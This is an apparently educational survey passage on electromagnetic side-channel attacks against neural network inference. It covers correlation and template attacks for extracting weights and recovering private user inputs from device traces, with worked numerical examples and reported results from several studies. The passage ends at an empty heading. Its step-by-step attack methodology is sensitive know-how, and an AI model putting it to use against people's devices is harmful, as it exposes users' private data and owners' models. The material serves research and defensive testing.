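# Deep learning side-channel analysis of raw electromagnetic traces from neural network inference

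## What the electromagnetic signal of a running neural network can give away

Side-channel analysis recovers information from the physical side effects of computing. The time a chip takes, the current it draws and the weak electromagnetic field it emits all vary slightly with the data it handles. Anyone who can measure this variation may be able to recover data that the software keeps secret, without touching the software. Deep learning side-channel analysis (DLSCA) uses a trained neural network to do this. The measured device may also run a neural network, for instance one that sorts photographs. This victim network processes a user's data on the device, while the attack network runs on the attacker's computer and predicts something about that data from the signal.

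### Why a chip radiates

Digital chips hold and move bits as voltages. To change a bit from 0 to 1, a transistor connects a short wire to the power supply and charge flows in; to change it back, another transistor lets the charge drain away. Electrically, the wire and the circuits attached to it form a small capacitor. Singh, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *From the Two-Capacitor Paradox to Electromagnetic Side-Channel Mitigation in Digital Circuits*, worked out where the energy of one such change goes. With capacitance $C$ and supply voltage $V_{DD}$, the supply delivers $CV_{DD}^2$. Half of that ends up stored in the capacitor, and the other half leaves as heat and radiation:

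$$E_{\text{heat}} + E_{\text{rad}} = \tfrac{1}{2} C V_{DD}^2$$

The chip's metal wiring acts as a poor antenna. Singh and colleagues put the radiation resistance of a short wire, which represents the energy it loses as radiation, at about $80\pi^2(\ell/\lambda)^2$ ohms, where $\ell$ is the length of the current path and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. For a wire a tenth of a millimetre long carrying a one-gigahertz signal (wavelength 30 centimetres), this is less than a ten-thousandth of an ohm, so nearly all the lost energy turns to heat. Most measurements therefore take place close to the chip, where a sensor picks up the magnetic field around the currents directly.

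Charge moves mainly when bits change. *Power Analysis Based Side Channel Attack* (2018) divides a chip's power consumption into a static part, which the design determines, and a dynamic part, which comes from switching and depends on both the operation and the data. A bit that stays at 0 adds almost nothing to the dynamic part. The electromagnetic field outside the chip therefore carries a faint trace of the bit changes inside, mixed with many other signals.

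### What the instruments record

A near-field probe is typically a small loop of wire. A changing magnetic field through the loop produces a voltage, which an amplifier strengthens and an oscilloscope records at fixed, very short intervals. The recorded values, or samples, from one run of the victim network form a trace. In *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel*, Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025) took 2.5 billion samples per second from an accelerator whose clock ticked 100 million times per second, or 25 samples per tick. Some of their traces contained tens of millions of samples.

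The alternative to using an electromagnetic probe is to measure the current the chip draws. *A VLSI Design Flow for Secure Side-Channel Attack Resistant ICs* (2007) points out that this captures the consumption of the whole chip at once, whereas a probe can single out a small area. However, measuring with a probe is more demanding.

Leakage is the part of the signal that varies with the secret, and a strong signal may contain little of it. Singh and colleagues show maps of a microcontroller during encryption in which the places with the highest amplitude do not always have the best signal-to-noise ratio, because the chip also does work unrelated to the key.

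Some of a network's structure is visible in the trace by eye. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) could count the six neurons in the hidden layer of a very small network, because the multiplications and the function that follows them leave distinct patterns. The trace of a language model shows coarser structure. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded a model producing an answer of five tokens (words or pieces of words). The trace had one wide block, in which the model processed the prompt and produced the first token, followed by four narrower blocks for the remaining tokens. At higher resolution, the signal for a single token showed the model's 16 layers in sequence, followed by the large multiplication that scores every token in the vocabulary.

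### Inference is arithmetic on private numbers

A neural network goes through two stages. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour; inference applies those fixed weights to new data. Side-channel attacks on deployed devices concern inference. Each neuron multiplies its inputs $x_i$ by weights $w_i$, adds up the products and a constant $b$ (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function:

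$$y = f\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

The results of one layer become the inputs of the next. Image networks mostly use convolution layers, which slide a small grid of weights across the picture and repeat the same calculation at every position. A single 2×2 grid that moves one pixel at a time over a 224×224 greyscale image needs about 199,000 multiplications, according to the formula in *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024). Every product and running total is an intermediate value that the chip has to represent as a pattern of bits.

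Suppose a weight is 3 and a pixel is 85. The product, 255, is 11111111 in binary. If the pixel is 0, the product is 00000000. On the microcontrollers that Batina and colleagues studied, the data wires reset to zero before each instruction, so loading the first product switches eight wires and loading the second switches none. They therefore assumed that the signal grows with the number of 1 bits, called the Hamming weight. Such an assumption is called a leakage model, and the right one depends on the chip.

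Data can also affect how long a step takes. Batina and colleagues measured each activation function 2,000 times. The simplest, ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, always took about 6 microseconds. Tanh, another common choice, took between 52 and 211 microseconds depending on its input.

The signal depends on both the operations the network performs and the data it processes. The operations are largely the same for every photograph, so the broad outline of a trace mostly reflects the network's design. The user's data causes smaller differences between traces with the same outline.

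Liu and colleagues observed such a difference on a neural network accelerator built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. They ran SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, on an image in which every pixel was zero and on ordinary images, and the traces looked substantially different. They suggest that the accelerator may skip multiplications by zero to save work, but they could not check this because its internal design is confidential. The comparison shows that the signal depends on the input, but it is an easy test, because an all-zero image differs from an ordinary photograph much more than a photograph of a dog differs from one of a cat.

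Subtler differences are hard to see in the traces. Horváth and colleagues recorded traces on the same type of board while a network classified handwritten digits, and could not tell the digits apart by eye. An attack network trained on 90% of the traces identified the digit correctly in 88.6% of the remaining 1,000, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

### Architecture, weights, and the user's data

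An attacker may want a deployed network's architecture, its weights, or its inputs and outputs. The architecture is the number, type and size of the layers. The weights are learned in training and are often the most valuable part commercially. *Kraken*, published in 2026, attempts to extract them from a graphics processor with a correlation attack, which tests guesses of a secret against measured signals. The architecture and weights belong to whoever built the network. Attribute recovery concerns the inputs and outputs, which belong to the person using it.

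For every weight extraction method that Horváth and colleagues surveyed, the attacker must know the architecture or extract it first, and the usual methods also require the exact inputs. Reconstructing an input value by value through correlation requires the weights instead, so errors in stolen weights carry over into the reconstructed input.

In attribute recovery, the attack network predicts a property of the victim network's input without reconstructing the image or text itself. The property can be a category or anything else the training labels describe. An attacker on a cipher has to recover the exact key, but Liu and colleagues argue that someone prying into a medical record may only want to know whether the patient has a certain disease. The predicted property contains less information than the full input, but it can be the information that causes harm.

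### Learning on one device, reading another

A non-profiled attack uses only the target's traces. The attacker guesses a piece of the secret, predicts the signal with a leakage model, and keeps the guess that fits best. This generally takes many traces of the same secret, which an attacker can collect from a cipher because it reuses its key. A user's input is harder to recover because, as Horváth and colleagues note of security camera frames, it never repeats exactly. Correlation attacks can get around this by splitting one trace into segments for its many multiplications, but this requires detailed knowledge of the victim network.

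In a profiled attack, the attacker first collects labelled traces from a copy of the target device, or from the target itself, and learns from them how different data appear in a trace. A single trace may then be enough to recover the real secret. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, call every profiled attack a template attack, while Liu and colleagues count template attacks and DLSCA as two kinds of profiled attack. The narrower usage is more helpful because it distinguishes template attacks, which fit a specific statistical distribution to each class, from DLSCA, which does not.

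Take a device that sorts photographs, and an attacker who wants to know whether a picture shows a dog or a cat.

1. In the profiling phase the attacker runs the victim network on a device like the target. They feed it a picture of a dog, record one trace and file the trace under "dog". They do the same with a cat, and repeat with thousands of different pictures. Then they train the attack network to predict the label from the trace. Nobody tells it which multiplication happened when, or which moments in the trace matter.
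2. In the attack phase the owner of the target device runs a photograph that the attacker has never seen. The attacker records one trace, without a label, and passes it to the attack network, which returns a score for "dog" and a score for "cat". The higher score is the answer.

The attack network in this example can output only two labels. It will output one of them even if the owner's photograph shows something else, such as a horse, so the attacker has to anticipate which categories matter.

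Liu and colleagues recorded between 10,000 and 13,000 traces per dataset, one for each image, and the recording took between 2 and 30 hours. They used 90% of the traces for profiling and treated the other 10% as the victim's. This is reasonable for a first test, but it is easier than the task in the example, where the two phases involve separate devices.

### From ciphers to ScaAR

Side-channel analysis developed through work on ciphers. Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun introduced power analysis to the open research community in 1998, and work on electromagnetic signals followed within a few years. In a textbook example, a simple implementation of RSA encryption squares a number for every bit of the key and also multiplies only when the bit is 1. Squaring and multiplying look different in a trace, so an attacker can read the key bit by bit. The attack exploits a weakness in the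 implementation rather than in the mathematics of RSA.

Neural networks became a side-channel target in 2018, when one group recovered input images from the power consumption of an FPGA accelerator by exploiting a feature of its design. In October of that year Batina and colleagues posted the first version of CSI NN, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2019. On two microcontrollers they recovered the number of layers and neurons, the activation functions and the weights of small networks. When the network was already known, they recovered its inputs from a single measurement. The methods came straight from attacks on ciphers, except that they allowed for small errors, because a weight that is off in the fourth decimal place is still useful, while a key has to be exact.

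Attacks on inputs in the following years tended to rely on inside knowledge. Liu and colleagues list the typical assumptions: access to the hardware design or the program code, known weights, a hand-set threshold to separate dark pixels from bright ones, or traces aligned to the clock cycle. Their attack, ScaAR, first posted in January 2025, needs none of these. It trains on raw traces, with no averaging or alignment in the main experiments, and each trace is annotated only with an attribute label. The digit experiment by Horváth and colleagues had tried the idea the year before. The groups are not independent, because Lejla Batina of Radboud University co-wrote CSI NN, the survey, ScaAR and the 2026 study of language models. Agreement among these four papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate laboratories would be.

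ScaAR's threat model assumes an attacker who can get physically close to the target at least once, has a profiling device "sufficiently similar" to it, and has the skill and computing power to record traces and train on them. The attacker listens without interfering with the device, and does not know the target's weights, or its inputs and outputs during the attack. The target has no protection against side-channel leakage. Liu and colleagues give the example of a phone that labels its owner's photographs. The attacker profiles a phone of similar make, then hides an antenna near the locked original. Liu and colleagues did not carry out this scenario, but took their measurements from an FPGA board and single-board computers.

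The attacker in this model cannot see inside the victim network, including its weights, but can run it at will. In the experiments, the profiling and test traces always came from the same network. To attack a mass-market product, an attacker may only need to buy a second unit. A network that exists only on the target device is much better protected, unless the attacker gets time alone with the device to profile it there. The tests also had the device run one inference at a time, and on the single-board computers Liu and colleagues lowered the processor's clock speed so that the oscilloscope could keep up.

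## Correlation attacks and what they need to know

In a correlation attack, the attacker guesses a secret many times and keeps the guess that best fits the measurements. The attacker guesses a cipher's key one byte at a time, and usually guesses a neural network's weights one at a time.

### From a guess to a ranking

Suppose the attacker wants a weight $w$ and can run the victim network on inputs they know. The attack then has five steps.

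1. Choose an intermediate value that combines a known number with a small part of the secret. The simplest is the product of the weight and one input.
2. List every value the weight could have. An 8-bit weight has 256 candidates.
3. For each candidate $g$ and each known input $x_i$, calculate the product and use a leakage model to turn it into a predicted signal strength $h_{i,g}$.
4. At every time point $t$, calculate how closely these predictions rise and fall with the measured samples $m_i(t)$.
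5. Rank the candidates by the highest correlation each one reaches.

The fourth step uses Pearson's correlation coefficient:

$$\rho_g(t) = \frac{\sum_i (h_{i,g}-\bar{h}_g)\,(m_i(t)-\bar{m}(t))}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_{i,g}-\bar{h}_g)^2 \;\sum_i (m_i(t)-\bar{m}(t))^2}}$$

The bars denote averages over all traces. The coefficient lies between −1 and 1, and a value near 0 means that predictions and measurements have no linear relationship. Scale and offset drop out of the formula, so the attacker doesn't need to know how many millivolts one extra bit adds to the signal.

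For a small example, take a chip that multiplies a secret weight by the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in five separate inferences. At the relevant time point the five traces read 2.1, 1.9, 4.2, 2.0 and 3.1. The leakage model is the Hamming weight, the number of 1 bits in the product. If the weight is 5, the products are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, or 101, 1010, 1111, 10100 and 11001 in binary. Counting the ones gives 2, 2, 4, 2 and 3, which is very close to the measurements. The same calculation for every candidate from 1 to 7 gives:

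| Candidate weight | Predicted leakage for inputs 1 to 5 | Correlation with the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 4 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0.92 |
| 3 or 6 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 4, 2, 3 | 0.997 |
| 7 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | undefined |

Candidate 5 has the highest correlation, but the other rows show how the method can fail. Candidates 3 and 6 always predict the same leakage as each other, because doubling a binary number just shifts its bits left and adds a zero. More traces cannot separate them under this leakage model. Candidate 10 would tie with 5 for the same reason if it were listed. Candidate 7 predicts the same leakage for every input, so the denominator is zero and the correlation is undefined. Candidate 1 is wrong but still reaches 0.92 because there are only five measurements. More varied inputs would normally lower its correlation.

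### Hamming weight and Hamming distance

The usual alternative to the Hamming weight is the Hamming distance, which counts the bits that change when a new value $b$ replaces an old value $a$:

$$HD(a,b) = HW(a \oplus b)$$

Here $\oplus$ marks the positions where the two numbers differ. If 10 (1010) overwrites 5 (0101), all four bits change, so the Hamming distance is 4, although the Hamming weight of 10 is 2. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) associates Hamming-weight leakage with values that travel over a bus, and Hamming-distance leakage with results that overwrite a register, a small store inside the processor.

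A neural network adds each product to a running total, so attackers generally target this partial sum:

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + w_i x_i, \qquad z_0 = 0$$

Adding 5 or 10 to a nonzero total usually changes different bits, so most ties between a weight and its double disappear. The first weight has no earlier total, so its ties remain. Floating-point numbers have a similar problem. They store a value as a sign, an exponent (the power of two) and a significand (the digits), and doubling the value only raises the exponent by one. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) compared the correct first weight with its strongest rival that differed only in the exponent. In at least 98% of cases, the two predicted Hamming weights were equal or differed by 1. An attacker can still distinguish such candidates in a noise-free simulation, but may not be able to in a real measurement.

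An attacker who targets partial sums must also recover the weights in order. They need the first weight to calculate the sum that the second weight changes, and the whole first layer to calculate the second layer's inputs. An error in one weight can therefore make the predictions for later weights wrong.

### What the attacker must know

Each prediction refers to a particular partial sum, so the attacker has to know the order of the chip's arithmetic. Software can add the same products in many different orders, or several at a time. Horvath and colleagues had no source code for the Nvidia library they attacked, so they disassembled the compiled program. With 16-bit weights, each result they targeted depended on one unknown weight. With 8-bit weights, a single instruction added four products to the total, so guessing the four weights together means about 4.3 billion candidates. An attacker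 who controls the inputs can avoid this by setting three of the four to zero.

They also needed a second device with identical hardware, so that they could change one weight at a time and look for the moments when the signal changed.

Correlating traces at a time point only makes sense if the chip performs the same step at that point in every trace. A graphics processor (GPU) runs many streams of instructions at once and doesn't start them at fixed times. Horvath and colleagues first stretched and compressed their traces until all the features lined up. This helped them find the leaking moments but weakened the leakage, so for the attack they returned to the original recordings and shifted each one to line up around the moment of interest. For the 16-bit weights, recording took 10 days and alignment another one or two. *Kraken*, the 2026 attack on a newer type of GPU circuit, doesn't use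 raw traces either. It averages the signal over three to five clock cycles because the leakage doesn't always fall in the same one.

The leakage model covers only the value under attack, so everything else the chip does at that moment counts as noise. This is a serious problem on accelerators, which compute many neurons at once. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) built a multiplier with an adjustable number of parallel units. In simulation, without electrical noise, the correct weight no longer ranked first at about 15 units. On an FPGA, where they measured the whole chip's power consumption, the attack failed from eight units onwards, even with 100,000 traces. The other units are worse than ordinary noise because they all multiply the same input, so activity in one unit can correlate with predictions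 meant for another. Brosch and colleagues conclude that an attacker on a larger accelerator needs a local electromagnetic probe that picks up only a few units.

Even a single unit was harder to attack than the simulation suggested. The chip loaded the next input while storing the first product, and the loading dominated the signal. The attack succeeded only by guessing the first two weights together, which took 65,536 combinations and about 20,000 traces. In the simulation, the right guess had a correlation of 1 and the best wrong guess about 0.2. On the real chip, the right guess had a correlation of about 0.79 and the best wrong guess about 0.77.

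The attacker must also know either the input or the weight in each multiplication to search for the other.

### Searching for an input

The worked example also applies when the weights are known and the input is secret. If the numbers 1 to 5 are the known weights, the attacker searches for an unknown pixel value, here 5. The calculation stays the same, but the five measurements now come from five moments in one trace, because the network multiplies each pixel by several weights. Batina and colleagues call this horizontal analysis and used it to recover inputs from a single trace. The scenario they considered was someone running private data, such as medical records, through a publicly available network.

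The number of useful measurements depends on the victim network's design. In a fully connected layer with 200 neurons, each pixel is used in 200 multiplications. In a convolution layer with a single 2×2 grid of weights, it is used in four at most, and the table above shows how well a wrong candidate can do with five. In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) point out that the accuracy of correlation methods depends heavily on the signal-to-noise ratio or on the number of neurons and weights, which they see as limiting the approach to clean signals and larger networks.

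Noise would matter less if the attacker could measure the same input repeatedly. Random noise differs from one trace to the next while the data-dependent signal stays the same, so averaging $N$ traces reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. In one experiment, *Kraken* averages 500 traces for each of 4,000 inputs, which makes the noise about 22 times smaller. But a user's photograph normally goes through the victim network only once, and averaging its trace with that of the next photograph would mix the signals from two secret inputs.

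Weights don't have this problem, because every trace that the attacker records, on any input, adds evidence about the same secret.

### Weight recovery on graphics processors

Batina and colleagues used 1,000 traces for each weight they tested on a simple microcontroller. BarraCUDA, led by Horvath, who also led the *SoK* survey, was the first attack to extract weights from a GPU through physical signals. It targeted two small Nvidia processors for embedded devices, running versions of the image network EfficientNet. Horvath and colleagues report extracting 9,564 parameters in 16-bit format from the first two layers on one processor, using up to 20 million traces, and 316 weights in 8-bit format from the first layer on the other, using up to 3 million.

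Horvath and colleagues knew the architecture and the inputs, and the weights were random rather than trained. Each 16-bit weight had about 35,000 candidates and took six minutes to extract once the traces were aligned. At that rate a million weights would take more than 11 years, although an attacker can divide the work among many machines. They thought a complete extraction was beyond their own means but within reach of a well-funded company or state. They also expected deeper layers to need no more traces than the first two.

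*Kraken* needs far fewer traces than BarraCUDA because it uses a different leakage model. A GPU runs its threads, or streams of instructions, in groups of 32. BarraCUDA predicted the signal of one thread, whereas Kraken adds up the predictions for all the results in a group that depend on the same weight. The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network with 8-bit weights. The network ran on Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. The paper gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one place and 100,000 in another, compared with millions for BarraCUDA. Combining three intermediate values that share a weight reduced the number to about 10,000 in one example.

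Kraken relies on chosen inputs, with three of every four set to zero. This won't work on a language model, which converts each word or piece of a word into a fixed list of numbers before the first multiplication. The paper still includes a test on the language model Llama 3.2 1B, with the antenna a metre from the GPU and a pane of glass in between. The attacker already knew the first seven weights in a group and looked for the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After 2 million traces, the correct weight ranked first for one of the model's matrices, fifth for another and twelfth for a third. Some information about the weights therefore reaches a metre away, but the paper says exploiting it isn't practical yet.

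### Why whole networks resist extraction

Qaiss and colleagues tested how far these attacks could go with perfect measurements by simulating an attacker who sees the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every partial sum. The attacker knows the architecture and extracts the weights in order, carrying any mistakes forward. The targets were trained image networks that use 16-bit floating-point numbers. Peter Horvath, Lejla Batina and Yuval Yarom worked on this study as well as on BarraCUDA and Kraken, so the criticism comes partly from people who built the attacks.

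| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces needed for a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES cipher (full key) | – | – | fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | about 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | more than 200,000 |

The figures for the networks use the Hamming distance, which worked better than the Hamming weight throughout. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so depth seems to matter much more than size. In VGG-11, the second layer needed 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. This contradicts the expectation in BarraCUDA that deeper layers would not need more traces than earlier ones. The ResNet-18 attempt with 200,000 traces failed in the second-to-last layer, after about 2,400 hours of GPU time that would cost more than $5,000 to rent.

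The first reason is rounding. A 16-bit floating-point number has only 10 bits for its significand, and the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow as the numbers get larger. Between 8 and 16 the gap is about 0.008. Suppose the running total is 8 and two candidate weights give products of 0.500 and 0.501. The chip stores 8.5 in both cases, so the two candidates are indistinguishable for that input. Qaiss and colleagues call this a collision. When they compared each correct weight with an immediately neighbouring value, about 25% of inputs collided for the first weight in a sum and about 50% for the second. For later weights the share approached 100% as the total grew. Ciphers behave very differently because their designers make sure a small change in the key scrambles the result.

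The second reason is that the data become less varied as they move through the network. An image classifier gradually discards detail until only the class is left, and many values in its deeper layers are zero. Correlation needs variation to compare candidates, as candidate 7 in the example showed. If an input to a weight is zero in every trace, the weight never affects the signal and the attacker cannot recover it.

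The attacker can partly make up for this. Ordinary images gave better results than random pixels, which most earlier attacks had used. Choosing the image position with the most varied inputs for each weight also helped. But random weights did not represent trained ones well. In a network with weights drawn at random between −5 and 5, as in BarraCUDA, the values grew too large for the 16-bit format from the fourth layer onwards, and extraction failed completely.

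An attacker who only wants a working copy has a much easier task. For the small network, even 150,000 noise-free traces didn't recover every weight exactly, but a copy made from 5,000 such traces was about as accurate at classifying images as the original, which scored 84.45%. Small errors tend to disappear during inference because rounding removes some of them and ReLU sets negative values to zero, even if they are slightly wrong. The copy was also nearly as useful as the original for designing images that fool the network.

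Noise increases the number of traces needed for even this approximate extraction. Qaiss and colleagues added random noise to the simulated leakage, which ranges from 0 to 16 bits for a 16-bit number. With a standard deviation of 4 bits, the small network took about 200,000 traces. With 8 bits it took 400,000, and with 16 bits even 800,000 weren't enough. To find a realistic level, they repeated BarraCUDA's experiment in simulation and raised the noise until the success rate matched, at a standard deviation of 850 bits. At that level, 12.24 million traces recovered the exact values of only 33.9% of the first-layer weights and 1.74% of the second-layer weights in a trained EfficientNet.

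The estimate of 850 bits is indirect and describes one measurement set-up. The simulation also takes one partial sum per weight from each trace, whereas Kraken combines several and needs far fewer traces than BarraCUDA. The study covers only floating-point networks, and Qaiss and colleagues acknowledge that networks with integer weights, like the one in Kraken, may be easier to attack. Even so, nobody in this line of work has extracted a complete trained network of realistic depth from a real GPU.

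### Why attribute recovery is a separate question

An attacker who only wants to know whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat doesn't need any of these weights, because the victim network applies the same ones to every photograph. It therefore doesn't matter to this attacker that two neighbouring weights produce the same partial sum. The attack also doesn't recover values in a chain, where an early mistake could spoil the later ones.

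The loss of variety in deeper layers may even help the attacker. Those layers discard much of the detail in a photograph but keep what the network needs to classify it, and the class may be what the attacker wants to learn. Qaiss and colleagues didn't test this, and it wouldn't apply to an attribute that the victim network doesn't use.

Noise and parallel computation affect both kinds of attack because they change the trace itself. The attribute attacker also usually gets only one trace of each secret instead of millions, so successful weight extraction doesn't prove that one trace reveals an attribute. User data may still leak when weight extraction fails, so a manufacturer who has tested a device only against weight extraction still has to test it for attribute leakage.

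## Template attacks and the step to a trained classifier

A correlation attack assumes a leakage model. In a template attack, the attacker instead measures how a device's signal looks for each possible value of the secret, then checks which value's measurements best fit the target's trace. The method comes from research on ciphers, and its inventors designed it for attackers who get only one trace. An attacker who wants to know what a user's photograph shows also gets only one trace.

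### Judging a single trace

*Template Attacks* (Chari, Rao and Rohatgi, 2002) describes an attack on RC4, a cipher that mixes the key into a table of 256 bytes before encrypting. A well-designed system does this once per key, so the attacker can record only one trace of it, which is too few for a correlation attack. Looking at the traces didn't help either. In one comparison, two traces made with the same key differed more than two made with different keys. The effect of the key became clear only in averages of several dozen traces.

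Chari and colleagues measured the distribution of the noise and used it to classify a single trace, whereas earlier attacks tried to average the noise out. Their attack has five steps.

1. On an identical device that they can program, the attacker records about 1,000 traces for each class. In a cipher, a class is one value of a small part of the key.
2. They average the traces of each class.
3. They keep only the points of interest, the time points at which these averages differ most.
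4. For each class, they calculate how the noise varies at these points. The average and the noise statistics together form the template.
5. They record one trace from the target and pick the class under which that trace is most likely.

With $T$ points and $n_c$ profiling traces $x_i$ in class $c$, the template consists of a mean vector and a covariance matrix:

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \Sigma_c=\frac{1}{n_c-1}\sum_i (x_i-\mu_c)(x_i-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

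The diagonal of $\Sigma_c$ holds the variance at each point, and the other entries show how the noise at two points rises and falls together. If the noise follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), a new trace $x$ has the log-likelihood

$$\log p(x\mid c)=-\tfrac12\Big[T\log 2\pi+\log|\Sigma_c|+(x-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}(x-\mu_c)\Big]$$

The last term is the squared distance between the trace and the class mean, measured relative to the noise. Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with the prior $P(c)$, which is how common the class is to begin with:

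$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid c)\,P(c)}{\sum_j p(x\mid j)\,P(j)}$$

Suppose a single point of interest averages 10 for "dog" and 14 for "cat" in profiling, with a standard deviation of 2 for both, and its value in the target's trace is 11. Without the terms that both classes share, the log-likelihood is −(11−10)²/8 = −0.125 for "dog" and −(11−14)²/8 = −1.125 for "cat". The difference is 1, so a value of 11 is $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as likely for a dog as for a cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, the probability of "dog" is 2.7/3.7, or 73%. If the owner has three times as many pictures of cats as of dogs, the odds become 2.7 to 3, and "cat" is the better answer, with a probability of 52%.

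With equal priors, the attacker answers "dog" for readings below 12 and "cat" for readings above it, and misclassifies about 16% of them. A second time point can reduce this error even if its average is the same for both classes. Suppose the noise at the two points has a correlation of 0.8. If the second reading is high, the first is probably too high as well. The attacker can use the covariance matrix to correct for this, which reduces the error to about 5%.

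Chari and colleagues saw a similar benefit on RC4, using 42 points for each key byte. When they ignored the relationships between points, they misclassified as many as 35% of the traces for some similar keys. With the full covariance matrix, they correctly classified 99.3% of traces from ten deliberately similar key bytes. They estimated that they would correctly classify about 95% across all 256 values of a byte.

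A template attack can recover a longer key byte by byte, keeping a few likely candidates at each step. A cipher spreads small differences in the key through its later calculations, so a wrong candidate that survives one step usually fails at the next. An attacker who wants the class of a photograph makes only one decision, so there are no later steps to correct a mistake.

Chari and colleagues called their method the strongest possible side-channel attack in an information-theoretic sense. Wu, Perin and Picek point out in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023) that this claim depends on Gaussian noise and unlimited profiling traces, which an attacker rarely has.

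### When the covariance matrix outgrows the data

A covariance matrix for $T$ points has $T(T+1)/2$ distinct entries, which is 903 for the 42 points on RC4 and 500,500 for 1,000 points. A raw trace of 11.25 million samples, which lasts 4.5 milliseconds at the sampling rate Liu and colleagues used, would need about 6.3 × 10¹³ entries, or about 250 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

The attacker also needs enough traces to estimate the matrix, so more storage alone wouldn't solve the problem. Choudary and Kuhn (2014) explain in *Efficient Template Attacks* that the number of traces must exceed the number of points. A hundred traces can differ from their average in at most 99 independent directions, so the estimated noise in every other direction is zero. The matrix then has no inverse, and the attacker can't calculate the likelihood. In practice, they needed at least 3,000 traces per class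 for 1,250 points because some points were strongly correlated.

If the noise is similar in every class, the attacker can estimate one covariance matrix from all the traces. This lets the attacker use many more points per trace, but still too few for raw traces. Liu and colleagues had about 9,000 profiling traces in ten classes in their smaller datasets. With that many traces, an attacker could use fewer than 900 points per trace with separate covariance matrices and fewer than 9,000 with a pooled one, while some of their traces had tens of millions of points.

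The attacker therefore has to shorten the traces first. In *Template Attacks in Principal Subspaces* (2006), Archambeau, Peeters and colleagues called choosing time points a major practical concern. They proposed principal component analysis, which replaces the time points with a few weighted sums that capture the largest differences between the class averages. Fisher's linear discriminant analysis instead uses weighted sums in which these differences are large compared with the noise.

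Choudary and Kuhn compared such methods on an 8-bit microcontroller that loaded a byte from memory. They recorded 786,432 traces of 2,500 samples each, covering all 256 possible values. Following the common guideline of keeping at most one point per clock cycle left them with six to ten points. When they had fewer than ten traces to attack, keeping 75 to 125 points and pooling the covariance gave more than one additional bit of information about the byte. With enough traces of the same byte, they could recover all eight bits. The conditions were favourable, because they profiled and attacked the same device and every neighbouring instruction processed only zeros.

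Like correlation attacks, all of these methods need aligned traces, because averaging misaligned ones blurs the difference that the attacker is looking for.

### Why "dog" is harder than a key byte

In the byte-loading experiment, every trace in a class came from the same value, so they differed mainly because of noise. Choudary and Kuhn's argument for pooling depends on this, because subtracting the class average then leaves mostly noise, which should look much the same for every value.

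The class "dog" covers thousands of different pictures, and the victim network performs a different calculation for each one. Subtracting the average "dog" trace from a single trace leaves the noise plus the differences between dog pictures. These differences need not follow a bell curve. For instance, pictures with bright and dark backgrounds could form separate clusters within the class.

This can defeat a template attack. Suppose each trace has two time points, whose values are equally likely to be (1, 1) or (−1, −1) in class A, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) in class B. Neither point alone distinguishes the classes, because each is 1 or −1 equally often in both. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so an attacker who selects points by comparing averages would discard both points.

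If the attacker keeps them, the result depends on the covariance matrix. With many traces, the estimates approach

$$\Sigma_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_B=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_{\text{pooled}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

With the pooled matrix, the two templates are identical and the attacker can only guess. Separate matrices capture how the points move together in class A and in opposite directions in class B. These two matrices have no inverse because the example has no noise, but adding a noise variance of 0.1 at each point makes them invertible. Leaving out the terms that both classes share, the score of the trace (1, 1) is then about −0.5 for class A and −10 for class B, so A is clearly the better answer.

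A network with two hidden neurons can also separate the classes. Using ReLU, the neurons calculate

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;-x_1-x_2)$$

| Trace | Class | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1+h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving each class its own covariance matrix doesn't always help. Suppose three time points each have the value 1 or −1, and class A contains the combinations whose product is 1, while class B contains those whose product is −1. If the combinations in each class are equally likely, every average is zero and no two points are correlated. Both classes then have the same mean and covariance matrix, so Gaussian templates can't distinguish them, but a network with a few more hidden neurons can.

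Real classes may be easier to separate than these. Liu and colleagues compared the average trace of one image class with that of the others and found a statistically significant difference near the victim network's first convolution. A template attack might be able to use such a difference. They compared their main attack network only with two other deep learning models, so their results don't show how much a network improves on a template attack on these traces.

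### Predicting the label directly

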